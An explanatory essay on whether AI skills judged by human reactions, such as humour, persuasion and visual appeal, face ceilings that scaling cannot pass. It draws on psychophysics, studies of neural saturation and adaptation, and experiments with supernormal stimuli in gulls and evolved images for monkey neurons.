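# Do capabilities defined by human reactions have ceilings that scaling cannot pass?

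## What is a capability defined by human reactions, and where could its ceiling lie?

A reaction-defined capability is a skill that succeeds only if a person responds in a particular way. Examples include amusing someone, changing someone's mind and making a picture that people enjoy looking at. Success at an externally checked capability depends instead on something other than a person's reaction, such as a proof checker, a compiler or the final position of a chess game. Developers have made artificial intelligence (AI) systems better at both kinds of skill largely by scaling them, which means adding parameters, data or computing power. But an improvement in a reaction-defined skill counts only if people respond to it, and their capacity to respond does not grow with the model. Such a skill might therefore have a ceiling, a level of success that no further improvement in the system can raise.

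Mathematics gives the clearest case of an external check. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI model Claude, and it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code within a day, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the intended statement, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, published the scripts he used to check it so that anyone can rerun them. Human judgment was needed only to agree that the formal statement matches what number theorists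 mean by the hypothesis. Nobody had to enjoy the proof, or even follow it, and it is correct even though Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, described it as basically incomprehensible.

If no audience ever finds a joke funny, it has failed, and no checker can overrule the audience. Audiences more or less decide by vote whether a joke is funny, whereas "math answers aren't determined by votes", as the columnist Marilyn vos Savant put it in a line quoted in Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*

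The same object can be judged by an external check or by its effect on people, depending on what they want from it. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, report that many mathematicians are deeply unhappy with recent AI proofs, and they argue that a proof ought to be something people can share and understand. Alpöge's file passes an external check as a certificate that the hypothesis is true, but it has mostly failed so far as an explanation, because an explanation has to help mathematicians understand.

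Engineers draw a similar line for practical reasons. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) calls a task verifiable when it has a definitive right answer, and non-verifiable when the criteria are subjective, as with aesthetics or creativity. The first rule in *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing tests for AI, is that a program must be able to check the answer, so the guide rejects tasks like "make this game more fun". Wei proposes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. If he is right, models could improve more slowly at jokes than at proofs because jokes give a poor training signal, even if human reactions impose no ceiling.

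### When the reaction is only a proxy

A comedian's goal is to amuse people, so their amusement is itself the success. A rater's approval of a translation is only a proxy for whether the text carries the meaning of the original, and a rater who cannot read the original may well prefer a fluent mistranslation. Translation scores can go flat while the translations keep improving, because raters who cannot tell a good translation from an excellent one will give both the same mark. A bilingual expert could still detect the improvement. But if people's amusement has stopped rising, and the test measured it properly, there is no further success for an expert to detect.

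Human reactions can also be a loose proxy for the ability they are meant to measure. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, gathered 317 million human judgments on 2.8 million texts from seven fields, including mathematics and humour. They chose fields where editors, juries and voters decide what is good. On a mathematics question-and-answer site, automatic correctness checks barely predicted which answers were accepted. The checks scored at most 0.55 on a measure where 0.5 is chance, while written criteria such as a brief and clear argument scored about 0.65. This doesn't prove that readers ignore correctness, because the checks were fairly crude programs and most of the posted answers may have been right anyway. Still, a model that learned only to win acceptance would learn many things other than mathematics.

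Persuasion can fall under either description. An advertiser has succeeded once someone's mind is changed, so this kind of persuasion is defined by human reactions. When a doctor talks a patient into taking an effective drug, the changed mind is only a step towards the patient's health, which a blood test can check.

Philosophers call properties such as funniness response-dependent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Response-Dependence*, a thing has such a property if and only if a certain subject would respond to it in a certain way in certain circumstances. Colour is the traditional example, since being red has to do with how a thing looks to normal people in normal light. A similar formula can be written for being circular (a shape is circular if perfect detectors of circles would judge it so), but it works only because the description of the detectors already contains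 the right answer. Deen, in *What Could It Mean to Say That Today's Stand-Up Audiences Are Too Sensitive?* (2020), groups "funny" with "scary" and "disgusting", then considers the objection that an audience can be wrong, since people laughing at genocide would not make it funny. Some philosophers answer that the funny is whatever merits amusement. On that view, a joke could in principle keep getting funnier after its audience could laugh no harder. For a capability, the simpler definition based on actual responses is enough, because the skill is making people laugh.

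### Sender, receiver and four places for a limit

Psychologists separate the production of humour from its perception; *The relationship between openness to experience and humor production* assigns the one to the creator and the other to the recipient. The same split gives a simple model of every reaction-defined skill. The sender makes the joke, argument or picture, and the receiver is the person whose reaction decides how good it is. The sender's ability *a* determines the strength or quality of the stimulus, *s = g(a)*. The response function *f* then turns the stimulus into a reaction, *r = f(s)*. By the chain rule, a little more ability changes the reaction by

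*dr/da = f′(s) × g′(a)*

This product is zero if either factor is zero. So when joke ratings stop rising with model size, the larger model may be writing no better jokes, or it may be writing better ones that people don't react to any more strongly, and the ratings alone don't show which. Researchers can plot the curves of the senses because instruments measure *s* directly for a light or a sound. Nobody has a unit for the quality of a joke other than the laughs, so the second explanation is hard to test.

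A ceiling could sit at any of four points along the path from sender to score. A scale limit lies in the measuring instrument. A diner who gave last week's dinner five out of five stars cannot rate a better dinner any higher, but a new instrument removes this limit. A receiver limit lies in how strongly a person can react. Someone who is already laughing too hard to breathe will not laugh twice as hard, however much the sender improves the joke.

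An audience limit arises because people differ. Take a household that cooks one curry for two people, on a heat scale from 0 to 10. One of them likes a heat of 2 and the other a heat of 8, and each takes a point off a perfect 10 for every step away from the favourite. Any heat between 2 and 8 then gives an average of 7. No cook, however skilled, can beat 7 by adjusting the heat of a single pot, while two pots would score 10. In general, the best average that one output can reach is never higher than the average of what each person would give to their own favourite:

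*max over x of the average of fᵢ(x) ≤ the average of (max over x of fᵢ(x))*

Here *x* is the output and *fᵢ* is the response of person *i*. The gap between the two sides is the most that could be gained by tailoring the output to each person, so an AI system that writes for each person separately could exceed a limit that applies to a comedian performing for a full room.

An access limit comes from the time, attention and willingness people give the sender. A charity's appeal letter, however moving, raises nothing from a household that throws it away unopened. Some of the things Deen lists as spoiling a comedy set are also access limits, such as a loud group talking at the back of the club. The same audience could laugh at the same jokes on another night.

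All of these differ from diminishing returns, where each further increase in resources adds less but gains may never stop. If *r = log₁₀ s*, raising the stimulus *s* from 10 to 100 to 1,000 raises the reaction *r* from 1 to 2 to 3, and every further factor of ten adds another point. If *r = s/(1 + s)*, the same stimuli give reactions of 0.91, 0.99 and 0.999, and the reaction never reaches 1. Both curves flatten on an ordinary axis, so it can be hard to tell from a few noisy data points which one a capability follows. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that weather forecasting contains both patterns. Small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially, so more exact measurements lengthen a reliable forecast only logarithmically, which is a case of diminishing returns. But some uncertainty at the scale of atoms cannot be removed, and that sets a ceiling.

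### Human judgment as the ground truth

A simpler argument for a ceiling does not depend on the shape of any curve. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, mostly explains how systems trained on human answers can outdo the people who gave them. He makes an exception for tasks where human judgment determines which answers are correct. For example, a sentence means what people take it to mean, so a computer cannot understand it better than everyone does. For such tasks, he says, human-level performance is the ceiling by definition.

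How restrictive that ceiling is depends on what "better than humans" means, and Cunningham distinguishes several senses. In the weakest, the AI only has to make smaller errors than people make on average. In the sense he calls "super-strong", it has to make smaller errors than an imaginary panel in which the best human for each question answers it. Only the super-strong sense is out of reach by definition. Suppose that 60 per cent of people find a certain joke funny and that the majority's verdict counts as correct. A person picked at random is correct 60 per cent of the time, and a model that always predicts the majority's verdict is correct every time. The model does better than people do on average, but it cannot do better than the people in the majority, who are right by definition.

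If the test takes a single random person's verdict as correct, everyone's score drops. Another random person will match it 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The model will match it 60 per cent of the time, and can't be expected to do better unless it has information about the person who supplied the verdict. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) likewise found by simulation that the rate at which human labellers agree with each other does not cap a model's score. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) cites that paper's case of models scoring 67 per cent where humans scored 57. It also reports that a limit remains. When the labels are only 60 per cent certain, a score above 80 per cent on a hundred or more items is close to impossible for people and machines alike.

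The argument also assumes that the labels record what people think. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) reports that human participants often disagreed with the single answer counted as correct on items from common AI tests. A model that predicted people's responses perfectly would lose marks on those items, so its score would level off below the maximum, which would look like a ceiling on ability.

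All this concerns recognising what people find funny. The definition limits producing something funny much less, because the audience decides what is funny but hasn't written the funniest possible joke. Cunningham attributes this gap between judging and producing to tacit knowledge, which people use when they judge but cannot consult at will. They can tell that a text is persuasive or a picture is pretty without being able to make one.

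His model treats a text or picture as a list of weighted features, and its appeal as the weighted sum. Suppose a joke has three possible features: a surprise ending, an explanation of the point, and brevity. Each counts as +1 if present and −1 if absent, and the weights that determine how much people laugh are 3, −2 and 1. A writer who wrongly believes that explanations help, and would put the weights at 3, 2 and 1, will include all three features and get a joke that scores 2. Leaving out the explanation gives a joke that scores 6. The writer would laugh more at the second joke on hearing it, but could not have arrived at it from conscious beliefs. A system that had learned the true weights from many people's reactions could search for the best combination.

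People seem to recognise humour before they can produce it. *The Early Humor Survey (EHS)* fitted curves to parents' reports about 219 children and estimated that half of children appreciate humour by two months of age and half produce it by eleven months. This order of development is little evidence of how far apart the two abilities remain in adults. For machines, Cunningham points to a system that Stiennon and colleagues trained on people's evaluations of summaries. Readers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70 per cent of the time. He adds the fair caution that it is unclear whether the human writers were trying to meet the standards the raters applied.

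Spangher and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from tacit knowledge. They suggest that AI may never surpass humans at the tasks that depend on it most, such as creative writing. But their experiments tested how well models predict which texts people reward and did not compare the best AI stories with the best human ones, so the suggestion goes well beyond the data. What makes a joke funny also proved easier to put into words than they had expected. On a large joke forum, explicit criteria, such as misdirection followed by a reveal, accounted for about 85 per cent of what their best model could predict about readers' votes. If that holds more widely, the main difficulty in writing jokes may be finding one that meets the standards, rather than knowing what the standards are.

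### How much room there is above the best humans

Whether an AI sender can outdo every human sender depends on headroom, the distance between the best human performance and the best performance possible. Heninger and Johnson say headroom might be small because a task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe. It might also be small because the task is so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly, like forecasting the weather beyond about ten days, where simulations do worse than a guess from historical records.

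Persuasion does not look much like tic-tac-toe, which people can easily learn to play perfectly. Nobody needs to persuade a listener who already agrees, but on contested questions even gifted speakers fail to change many listeners' minds. Researchers disagree about whether better arguments could persuade these listeners, so persuaders may have a lot of room to improve or almost none.

The other reason is stronger. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable in principle, and a persuader who cannot predict how a person will respond has trouble choosing what to say. A small experiment in *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) shows how poorly people can predict reactions. Fifteen professionals whose job is to turn website visitors into customers looked at 50 pairs of web pages and picked the version they thought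 had done better with real visitors. They did no better than chance, and even their confident picks were right only 49.3 per cent of the time. Yet every pair had a statistically significant winner, so visitors had reacted differently to the two pages. An AI judge that declined to answer when unsure scored 0.31 on the pairs it did judge, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.56. Fifty pairs is thin evidence, and choosing a web page is very different from changing a conviction, but the result suggests that the experts' failure at this task does not make it impossible for others.

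Unpredictability also protects a single person better than it protects a crowd. Heninger and Johnson note that the statistics of simple chaotic systems can be predictable even when individual outcomes are not. A sender who can try two versions of a message on ten thousand people does not need to predict which will work better. After enough trials, the sender will know, and the remaining question is how strongly people can react to any version.

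## Do human senses and judgments run out of range?

Researchers have measured how strongly people react to lights, sounds and weights since 1860, when Gustav Fechner published the first book on psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. The field's best-known results are the laws of Weber, Fechner and Stevens, and none of them contains a ceiling.

### Laws that never level off

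Fechner built on Ernst Heinrich Weber's observation that the smallest change a person can notice in a stimulus is a constant fraction of that stimulus. *Psychometric functions for temporal discrimination* states Weber's law as *ΔS = k × S*, where *ΔS* is the smallest noticeable change, *S* is the stimulus and *k* is the fraction. Rubin (1976), in *Frequency of occurrence as a psychophysical continuum*, gives 0.02 as a typical fraction for the senses. At that fraction, someone holding 100 grams would notice an extra 2 grams, but someone holding a kilogram would need an extra 20.

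Fechner assumed that every just noticeable change adds the same amount to the sensation. Each such change multiplies the stimulus by 1.02, so the sensation *ψ* grows with the logarithm of the stimulus:

*ψ = c × log S*

About 116 steps of 2 per cent make a tenfold increase, so going from 10 to 100 grams should add as much to the feeling of heaviness as going from 100 to 1,000.

In the 1950s Stanley Smith Stevens asked people to put numbers on their sensations directly. He found that a tenfold rise in the stimulus multiplies the sensation by a fixed factor, where Fechner had it adding a fixed amount. The result is a power law, which *On the difficulty to think in ratios* gives in this form:

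*ψ = c × Sᵃ*

The exponent *a* differs between senses. An exponent below 1 compresses differences in the stimulus, and one above 1 exaggerates them. The exponents below come from Appalachian State University's *Representative Exponents Stevens' Power Law*, except the one for shock, which is cited in *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli* (Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli, 2024).

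| Sensation | Exponent | A tenfold stimulus multiplies the sensation by |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a patch of light in the dark | 0.33 | 2.1 |
| Loudness, by sound pressure | 0.67 | 4.7 |
| Length of a line | 1.0 | 10 |
| Sweetness of sugar | 1.3 | 20 |
| Electric shock to the fingertips | 3.5 | 3,160 |

Volunteers could not confirm the last figure, because people can tolerate only about a threefold range of current at the fingertips. Over that range, the exponent gives a 47-fold increase in sensation.

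Zhou and co-authors show that Weber's law and the power law can both hold, although Stevens thought his results refuted Fechner. They suppose that a stimulus of intensity *S* produces an internal response with average *μ* and random noise *σ*. Ratings of strength reflect the average. The ability to tell two similar stimuli apart depends on how fast the average changes with intensity, relative to the noise, or *μ′/σ*. If *μ* = *Sᵃ* and the noise grows in proportion to the average, this ratio is proportional to 1/*S* whatever the exponent, which is Weber's law. So we can't infer how strongly people respond to stimuli from how finely they tell them apart.

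The logarithm and the power function both rise without limit. They describe diminishing returns at most, and the power function for electric shock doesn't show even those. But nobody can experience an endlessly brighter light, so the limit must come from something these laws leave out.

### Where the nerve cell stops

Sometimes the limit is on the stimulus a sender can produce, even if the senses could register more. Teghtsoonian and Teghtsoonian (1997) point out in *Range of acceptable stimulus intensities* that once water has dissolved all the sugar it can hold, adding more sugar can't make the solution any sweeter. For loudness and shock, pain usually stops the experiment before anyone finds the top of the range.

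Inside the eye the limit is easier to see. A light-sensitive cell has a maximum response, *R*max, and approaches it along a curve known as the Naka-Rushton function:

*R = R*max *× Iⁿ / (Iⁿ + Iₛⁿ)*

Here *I* is the intensity of the light and *Iₛ* is the half-saturation level, the intensity that produces half the maximum response. *Investigating the Ca2+-dependent and Ca2+-independent mechanisms for mammalian cone light adaptation* uses the version with *n* = 1 for the daylight cells of mice. This is the curve *r = s/(1 + s)* again, with light measured in units of *Iₛ*, so the cell gives 50 per cent of its maximum response at *Iₛ*, 91 per cent at 10 times *Iₛ* and 99 per cent at 100 times. Any further increase in light can add no more than 1 percentage point. *Matching visual induction effects on screens of different size* puts *n* at around 0.75 for photoreceptors. With that value, the response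 approaches its maximum more slowly (85 per cent at 10 times *Iₛ* and 97 per cent at 100 times), but the maximum is the same.

*Properties of a Glutamatergic Synapse Controlling Information Output from Retinal Bipolar Cells* describes a convention for measuring a cell's working range, from the light intensity that produces 5 per cent of the maximum response to the intensity that produces 95 per cent. With *n* = 1, the brighter light is 361 times as intense as the dimmer one. The eye as a whole distinguishes intensities over a ratio of at least millions to one, so it must use more than a single fixed response curve.

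### How wide is the range of sensation?

The physical ranges of the senses differ enormously. Against the eye's millions, the length of an object held between thumb and finger can vary only about a hundredfold. Robert Teghtsoonian proposed in 1971 that the ranges of sensation are nevertheless all the same size: the loudest tolerable sound feels as many times stronger than the faintest as the worst tolerable shock feels compared with the weakest. If so, a sense with a narrow physical range must have a steep power law, and its exponent should be

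*a = log(range of sensation) / log(range of stimulus)*

In 21 studies by Stevens and his associates, the exponents followed this pattern closely, with a correlation of 0.935. The range of sensation averaged 1.53 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a ratio of about 34 to 1. Experimenters probably avoid the extremes. If they used three quarters of each sense's full logarithmic range, the true maximum would be about 100 to 1.

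The 1997 experiment tested the idea on 20 people, who set the weakest and strongest levels they found acceptable for loudness, heaviness, handgrip, sniffing and electric shock. In a later session they adjusted each stimulus to match numbers from 1 to 35, which gave the measured exponents. For loudness, the acceptable range and the constant of 1.53 predicted an exponent of 0.69, which matched the measured value. The predictions were also close for heaviness (1.37 predicted, 1.42 measured) and handgrip (1.81 against 1.74), but less accurate for sniffing (1.72 against 2.13) and shock (3.06 against 2.62).

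A less interesting explanation for such a pattern is that people spread much the same numbers over whatever stimuli they get, so a narrow range of stimuli produces a steep curve whichever sense is tested. Poulton calculated in *Population norms of top sensory magnitudes and S. S. Stevens' exponents* that the range the experimenter chose accounted for 36 per cent of the variance in Stevens's exponents. The Teghtsoonians tried to rule this out by separately analysing the first sense each person judged, before that person could know which numbers were coming. The exponents were not reliably different, but each comparison included only four or five people.

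Poulton also asked 305 adults to write down a number for the most intense sensation they could experience. The median was about 1,070 for electric shock and about 42 for the smell of coffee, and one person answered infinity for cold. These numbers are hard to compare because the instructions gave no unit, so he had other people compare the extremes directly. They voted the most severe shock more intense than the brightest light by 24 to 4, and split 15 to 15 between the brightest light and the loudest noise. Some senses may well share a maximum, but it seems unlikely that all of them do.

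The figure of 34 to 1 does not hold at all for at least one judgment that isn't sensory. Rubin examined how people estimate the frequency of English words. In one experiment, the words' actual frequencies ranged over 300,000 to 1, and the exponent relating judged to actual frequency was 0.70, so the judgments ranged over nearly 6,800 to 1. But people were very bad at telling similar frequencies apart, and reliably noticed a difference only when one word was about 4.3 times as common as another. The whole range therefore holds only about nine just noticeable steps. A sensory range of 34 to 1 holds about 120, given Teghtsoonian's estimate that a sensation must change by 3 per cent for people to notice.

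### Half a dozen levels

People do much worse when they have to identify a stimulus on its own than when they can compare it with another. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller collected experiments in which listeners heard one tone at a time and had to say which of a known set it was. They almost never confused two or three tones, but they often made mistakes with five or more. Their answers carried at most about 2.5 bits of information, however many tones the experimenter added. That is enough to sort tones into about six classes without error. The limit was five classes for loudness and four for the saltiness of water. Across all the single qualities Miller reviewed, the average was about six and a half classes, and the range was three to fifteen.

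Spreading the tones over a much wider range of pitch hardly helped. A person who can identify five low tones in one session and five high tones in another cannot identify all ten when the experimenter mixes them. Listeners did better when the tones varied in six ways at once, including pitch, loudness and location, and could then distinguish about 150 classes.

A reader who rates how funny a single joke is makes this kind of isolated judgment. If funniness behaves like loudness, the reader can distinguish only about five levels, and an improvement smaller than one level will rarely change the rating. Expanding the scale from 10 points to 100 would not help, because the reader still could not distinguish more levels. The reader's amusement may still vary more finely than the ratings, and the same reader may notice smaller improvements when comparing two jokes side by side.

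### Adaptation

The eye covers its huge range partly by shifting each photoreceptor's response curve, so that the half-saturation level roughly follows the average light around the cell. Suppose that level starts at 1 and *n* = 1. A light of 10 drives the cell to 91 per cent of its maximum. Once the cell has adapted and its half-saturation level is 10, the same light produces only 50 per cent, and a light of 100 produces 91 per cent. If the light keeps rising tenfold and the cell keeps adapting, each rise causes a burst of activity that settles back to 50 per cent, so the cell never runs out of range but its settled response doesn't reflect the increase in light.

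Some cells that encode how much an animal wants something behave similarly. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* describes how neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, respond when monkeys choose between juices. Their firing rate rises linearly with the value of the juice on offer, and the slope is inversely proportional to the range of values available. One extra drop raises the firing rate by half its span when offers run from 0 to 2 drops, but by only a tenth when they run from 0 to 10.

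The same work found that changing the range of offers did not change the monkeys' preferences between juices, so the rescaling does not show that a monkey used to generous offers stops caring about one more drop. Something later in the decision circuit apparently corrects for the rescaling. *Multiple timescales of normalized value coding underlie adaptive choice behavior*, however, found that how sharply monkeys' choices depended on value changed with how widely recent rewards had varied. The size and even the direction of this effect differed considerably from case to case.

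Researchers also disagree about how far the brain rescales value. In one family of models, it divides the value of an option by an average of recent rewards, so a reward of 6 counts as 2 when the recent average is 3, and as 1 when the average has risen to 6. *Subpopulations of neurons in lOFC encode previous and current rewards* found the pattern these models predict in about 15 per cent of the rat neurons it examined. In people, *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* concludes that division describes the data poorly, even though valuing things relative to their context is widespread. *Is the whole the sum of its parts?* points out that the brain has reason to rescale somehow, because it may have to choose between houses one day and dishes on a menu the next.

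Adaptation could make ratings a poor record of progress in a capability defined by human reactions. An audience that hears better jokes every year might laugh only as much as before, yet still pick this year's jokes over last year's when it hears both. The monkeys' unchanged preferences make this plausible. Boredom with a familiar style is different because it may lead the audience to prefer something else.

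### Reactions that peak and fall

Unlike brightness and loudness, liking often falls once a stimulus becomes strong enough. Wilhelm Wundt, a nineteenth-century founder of experimental psychology, proposed that pleasure rises with the strength of a stimulus up to a peak and then declines into displeasure. Daniel Berlyne later applied this Wundt curve to art. According to *Examining Complexity across Domains*, his theory holds that complex works arouse people more than simple ones and that moderate arousal is the most pleasant, so people should generally prefer works of intermediate complexity.

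Sugar is a clean example because people can rate the same mouthful for both sweetness and liking. In *Sweet-taste liking is associated with preference for less risky and immediate rewards* (2026), 100 people rated five sugar solutions from 0.05 to 0.83 moles per litre. Perceived sweetness rose across the whole range. For 72 of the participants, liking peaked at 0.21 moles per litre, with a mean rating of 15, and fell to −16 at the strongest solution. The other 28 liked each stronger solution better and gave the strongest a mean rating of 51. The two groups did not differ reliably in how sweet they found any of the solutions.

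A mixed audience also limits how well liked a single solution can be. By these figures, if everybody must drink the same one, the best choice is 0.21 moles, with an average liking of about 14 over all 100 people. Giving each group its own favourite would raise the average to about 25. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, because the researchers grouped people by their liking for the strongest solution, which guaranteed that the groups would disagree about it.

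An average can even have a peak that hardly any individual shares. Güçlütürk, Jacobs and van Lier (2016), in *Liking versus Complexity*, had 30 people rate 144 computer-generated patterns and obtained the inverted U that Berlyne predicted. When they grouped the participants by their ratings, they found that twenty liked the patterns less as complexity increased and ten liked them more. Suppose the larger group gives simple, medium and complex patterns 7, 6 and 2, while the smaller group gives them 2, 6 and 7. The overall averages are 5.3, 6 and 3.7, so the medium pattern scores highest although neither group likes it best.

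Some individuals do have a peak, however, so not every peak comes from averaging. *Effects of Sweet-Liking on Body Composition Depend on Age and Lifestyle* tested 274 people in Britain and the United States. Some liked the taste more as sugar increased, some liked it less, and others liked a middle concentration most. This third group's peak, which is a receiver limit, usually falls between 0.21 and 0.3 moles per litre (roughly 70 to 100 grams of sugar per litre), according to *Quantifying Sweet Taste Liker Phenotypes*.

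Berlyne's theory has weaker support when applied to art. The shape of the curve can depend on which word the experimenter uses. In *Berlyne Revisited*, 77 women without musical training rated 92 short excerpts of music. After the researchers adjusted for familiarity, ratings of beauty followed an inverted U as complexity increased, while pleasantness fell and liking rose. The link between complexity and arousal held up much better, and *Berlyne Revisited* defends that part of the theory. *Revisiting Rossion and Pourtois with new ratings for automated complexity, familiarity, beauty* makes the more basic criticism that the theory cannot predict where the peak will be. Without that prediction, almost any rising or falling set of ratings could be one side of an inverted U.

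Even a genuine peak limits only the quality that the experimenter varied. A cook who has found the best amount of sugar for lemonade can still improve it with better lemons. Similarly, a more capable sender would stop at the peak for one quality and work on another, so an optimum for each quality does not show that the overall result has reached its ceiling.

### From loudness to funniness

Thurstone, in *The Measurement of Value*, noted that Fechner's law applies only to stimuli that have a physical magnitude as well as a felt intensity, so it does not cover jokes. For qualities like good handwriting, he proposed using comparisons alone. A person may judge the same specimen slightly better on some occasions than on others, and Thurstone assumed that these impressions follow a bell curve. The proportion of times people prefer one specimen to another then shows how far apart their averages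 are. If impressions of two specimens vary independently and by the same amount, and their averages are one standard deviation apart, people will prefer the better specimen about 76 per cent of the time, rising to 92 per cent at two standard deviations.

This gives a usable scale, but its zero and unit are arbitrary, so it cannot show that one joke is three times as funny as another, or that funniness grows with the logarithm of a joke's quality. If someone claims that *r = log q*, where *r* is amusement and *q* is quality, someone else can define a new measure of quality, *p = log q*, and the same jokes will follow the straight line *r = p*. This relabelling isn't possible with sound, because a microphone measures its pressure. The computing power used to train a model is also a physical quantity, but a plot of amusement against it combines the improvement in the model's jokes with the audience's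 response to them.

The exponents, the half-saturation levels and the range of 34 to 1 therefore have no known counterparts for jokes, pictures or arguments. The response is still bounded, however, because amusement, like brightness, depends on nerve cells that have a maximum firing rate. Relative judgment also carries over, since it is all that Thurstone's method requires.

Some older evidence suggests that adaptation may carry over too. Thurstone describes experiments in small Illinois towns in which high school students considered gambling a much more serious offence after watching a film about a gambler's life. A similar experiment at a Chicago high school found very little effect. He attributed this to the Chicago children seeing so many films that one more made little difference. The two groups must have differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

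Persuasion fits the analogy least well. A whispered "your house is on fire" will move a person more than a meaningless shout, because the listener acts on what the words mean. A limit on the strength of sensation therefore puts no particular limit on how much a message can change what someone believes or does.

Amusement and visual pleasure, which are closer to sensations, almost certainly have a maximum, but no finding in psychophysics shows how close today's best jokes and pictures come to it. They could produce 50 per cent of the maximum response or 99 per cent. A supernormal stimulus, an artificial one that draws a stronger reaction than the natural one it imitates, would be direct evidence that people can react more strongly than they do to what they already know.

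## Can a designed stimulus produce a stronger reaction than anything people already know?

If the best existing stimuli already drew the strongest possible reaction, a more capable sender could not produce a stronger one. Biologists have tested a version of this on birds. Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at the red patch on a parent's yellow beak. In 1950 the biologists Niko Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck reported that chicks peck even more at a long, thin red rod with three white stripes at the tip, although it looks very little like a gull. Because of that result, Hailman included an extremely long, thin bill among the models he showed to laughing gull chicks in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*.

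The size of the extra response is less certain than its direction. In another of Tinbergen's experiments, chicks pecked more at a black patch than a red one, although people often cite it as proof that they prefer red. Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) repeated that experiment in *Tinbergen revisited*. According to a report quoted in *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, chicks again pecked more at black under the original procedure, but they pecked more at red when the researchers showed every colour equally often. The number of pecks therefore depended partly on how often the chicks saw each model. The rod's count comes from a separate experiment but could have the same problem, so any exact percentage for its advantage deserves caution.

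Nobody has fully explained why the rod works so well. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought it resembled the parent's bill as a newly hatched chick sees it while crouching. Later experiments gave little support to this idea and some to another, that chicks are born preferring food that is red, thin or striped. Either way, the response depends on a few features, and natural selection only had to make it work for real bills. The response can keep getting stronger when one of those features goes beyond the natural range.

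Gulls are just as selective about their eggs. Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen, put about 200 painted fake eggs into a Dutch gull colony, along with square and giant ones. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, the birds hardly cared about colour or spots but did care about shape and size.

However, a designed joke would probably improve less on the jokes people know than the rod did on a beak. Comedians constantly drop the jokes that get no laughs, so the jokes people know are already the result of a long search, while gulls' beaks did not develop to attract as many pecks as possible.

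### Images designed for neurons

In 2019 two groups of neuroscientists published a more direct test. They had a computer search for images that would make chosen sites in a monkey's visual cortex fire as fast as possible, rather than guessing which feature to exaggerate.

Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo showed the same images to three monkeys and an artificial neural network, then matched parts of the network to individual sites in V4, a middle stage of visual processing in the brain. The network could then predict a site's response to any image, and the researchers used it to create images with the highest predicted response. Science News' *An AI used art to control monkeys' brain cells* reports that the designed images made 40 of the 59 sites fire more than any image of a real object did. The firing rate was generally 39 per cent above the site's maximum for real objects.

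How impressive this result is depends on how many natural images the designed ones were compared with. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* analyses what appear to be the same recordings and describes a set of 640 images showing 64 objects, such as cars, faces and fruit, in various positions. A larger set might well have included an image that produced a stronger response. The network also predicted responses to the designed images much less accurately than responses to natural ones, at about 54 per cent against nearly 90 per cent, according to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*. A better model might therefore have produced images that drew even stronger responses, but a single comparison can't show where the gains would stop.

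Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, directed the search with a neuron's actual firing instead of a model of the neuron. They recorded from six monkeys in the inferior temporal cortex, a later stage of visual processing that responds to complex shapes. Each run began with 40 random textures. A program kept the 10 images that drew the most firing, made 30 new ones by mixing and altering the codes that generated the previous images, and repeated this for up to 250 rounds, or about 7,500 different images in one to three hours.

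Firing in response to the evolving images rose significantly in 45 of the 46 runs. The best evolved image produced a significantly stronger response than the best natural image in 24 runs and a significantly weaker one in 1. In the other 21, the difference was not significant. The one site that responded more to a natural image did so only slightly, and its preferred photographs showed an animal caretaker in a protective mask and gown. The sets of natural images were again fairly small, ranging from about a hundred to 2,550.

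A follow-up shows how such searches level off. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) ran two searches at once for the same site, one through texture-like images and one through realistic images of objects. They analysed 154 sessions with two monkeys. Successful texture searches reached 80 per cent of their total gain after an average of 10 rounds in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, 14 in V4 and 22 in the posterior inferotemporal cortex.

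In that last area, when both searches succeeded, they ended at almost the same firing rate, 0.821 and 0.820 of the highest average in the session, even though their final pictures looked very different. We would expect this if both had come close to the neuron's own limit. But in V4 the texture search ended at 0.90 and the object search at 0.78. The neurons could fire faster than they did in the object search, so that search leveled off because of the limited range of images it could generate. An AI system's joke ratings could likewise level off because of the limited range of jokes it can write, even if its audience could laugh harder.

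Wang and Ponce also changed the final images of the object search step by step, in 10 to 20 directions each. After successful searches, 52 per cent of the directions that affected firing gave a bell-shaped curve and 12 per cent gave a steady slope. Most of these searches had therefore reached a peak, though a higher one might exist among very different images. Ponce and colleagues also left open whether their images were the best possible, and whether a neuron has a single best image. Neurons in mice may not have one. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* reports that researchers could change a neuron's best image considerably in certain directions and keep the response high, while smaller changes in random directions produced a response only about 55 per cent as strong.

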